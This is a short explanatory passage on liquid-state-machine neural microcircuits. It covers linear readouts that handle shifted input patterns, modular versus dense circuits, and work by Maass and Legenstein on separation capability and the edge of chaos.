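The readout may still succeed if the shifts move the state mostly parallel to the readout's boundary. Training on shifted copies can find weights that give such a boundary, if any exist. If the shifts change every weighted sum of the features as much as a change of pattern does, no linear readout can correct for them, whatever its margin.

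Four separate groups of neurons with few connections worked better than one densely connected group. They kept shifted copies of the same pattern closer together and different patterns further apart. The readouts in this comparison were single units trained by linear regression, so the comparison does not test the p-delta rule's margin. Across their experiments, Maass and colleagues found that adding readout neurons brought no significant improvement, and that the main limit was how well the circuit separated its inputs.

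The distance between pairs of states is not enough to identify the best circuit. In *Methods for Estimating the Computational Power and Generalization Capability of Neural Microcircuits*, the best-performing circuits were already somewhat chaotic by this measure. In *Edge of chaos and prediction of computational performance for neural circuit models*, Legenstein and Maass found that the transition to chaos predicts the best settings quite well but does not predict how other settings perform. They therefore propose directly estimating how well the circuit separates different inputs for a linear readout and how well the result generalises to new inputs.
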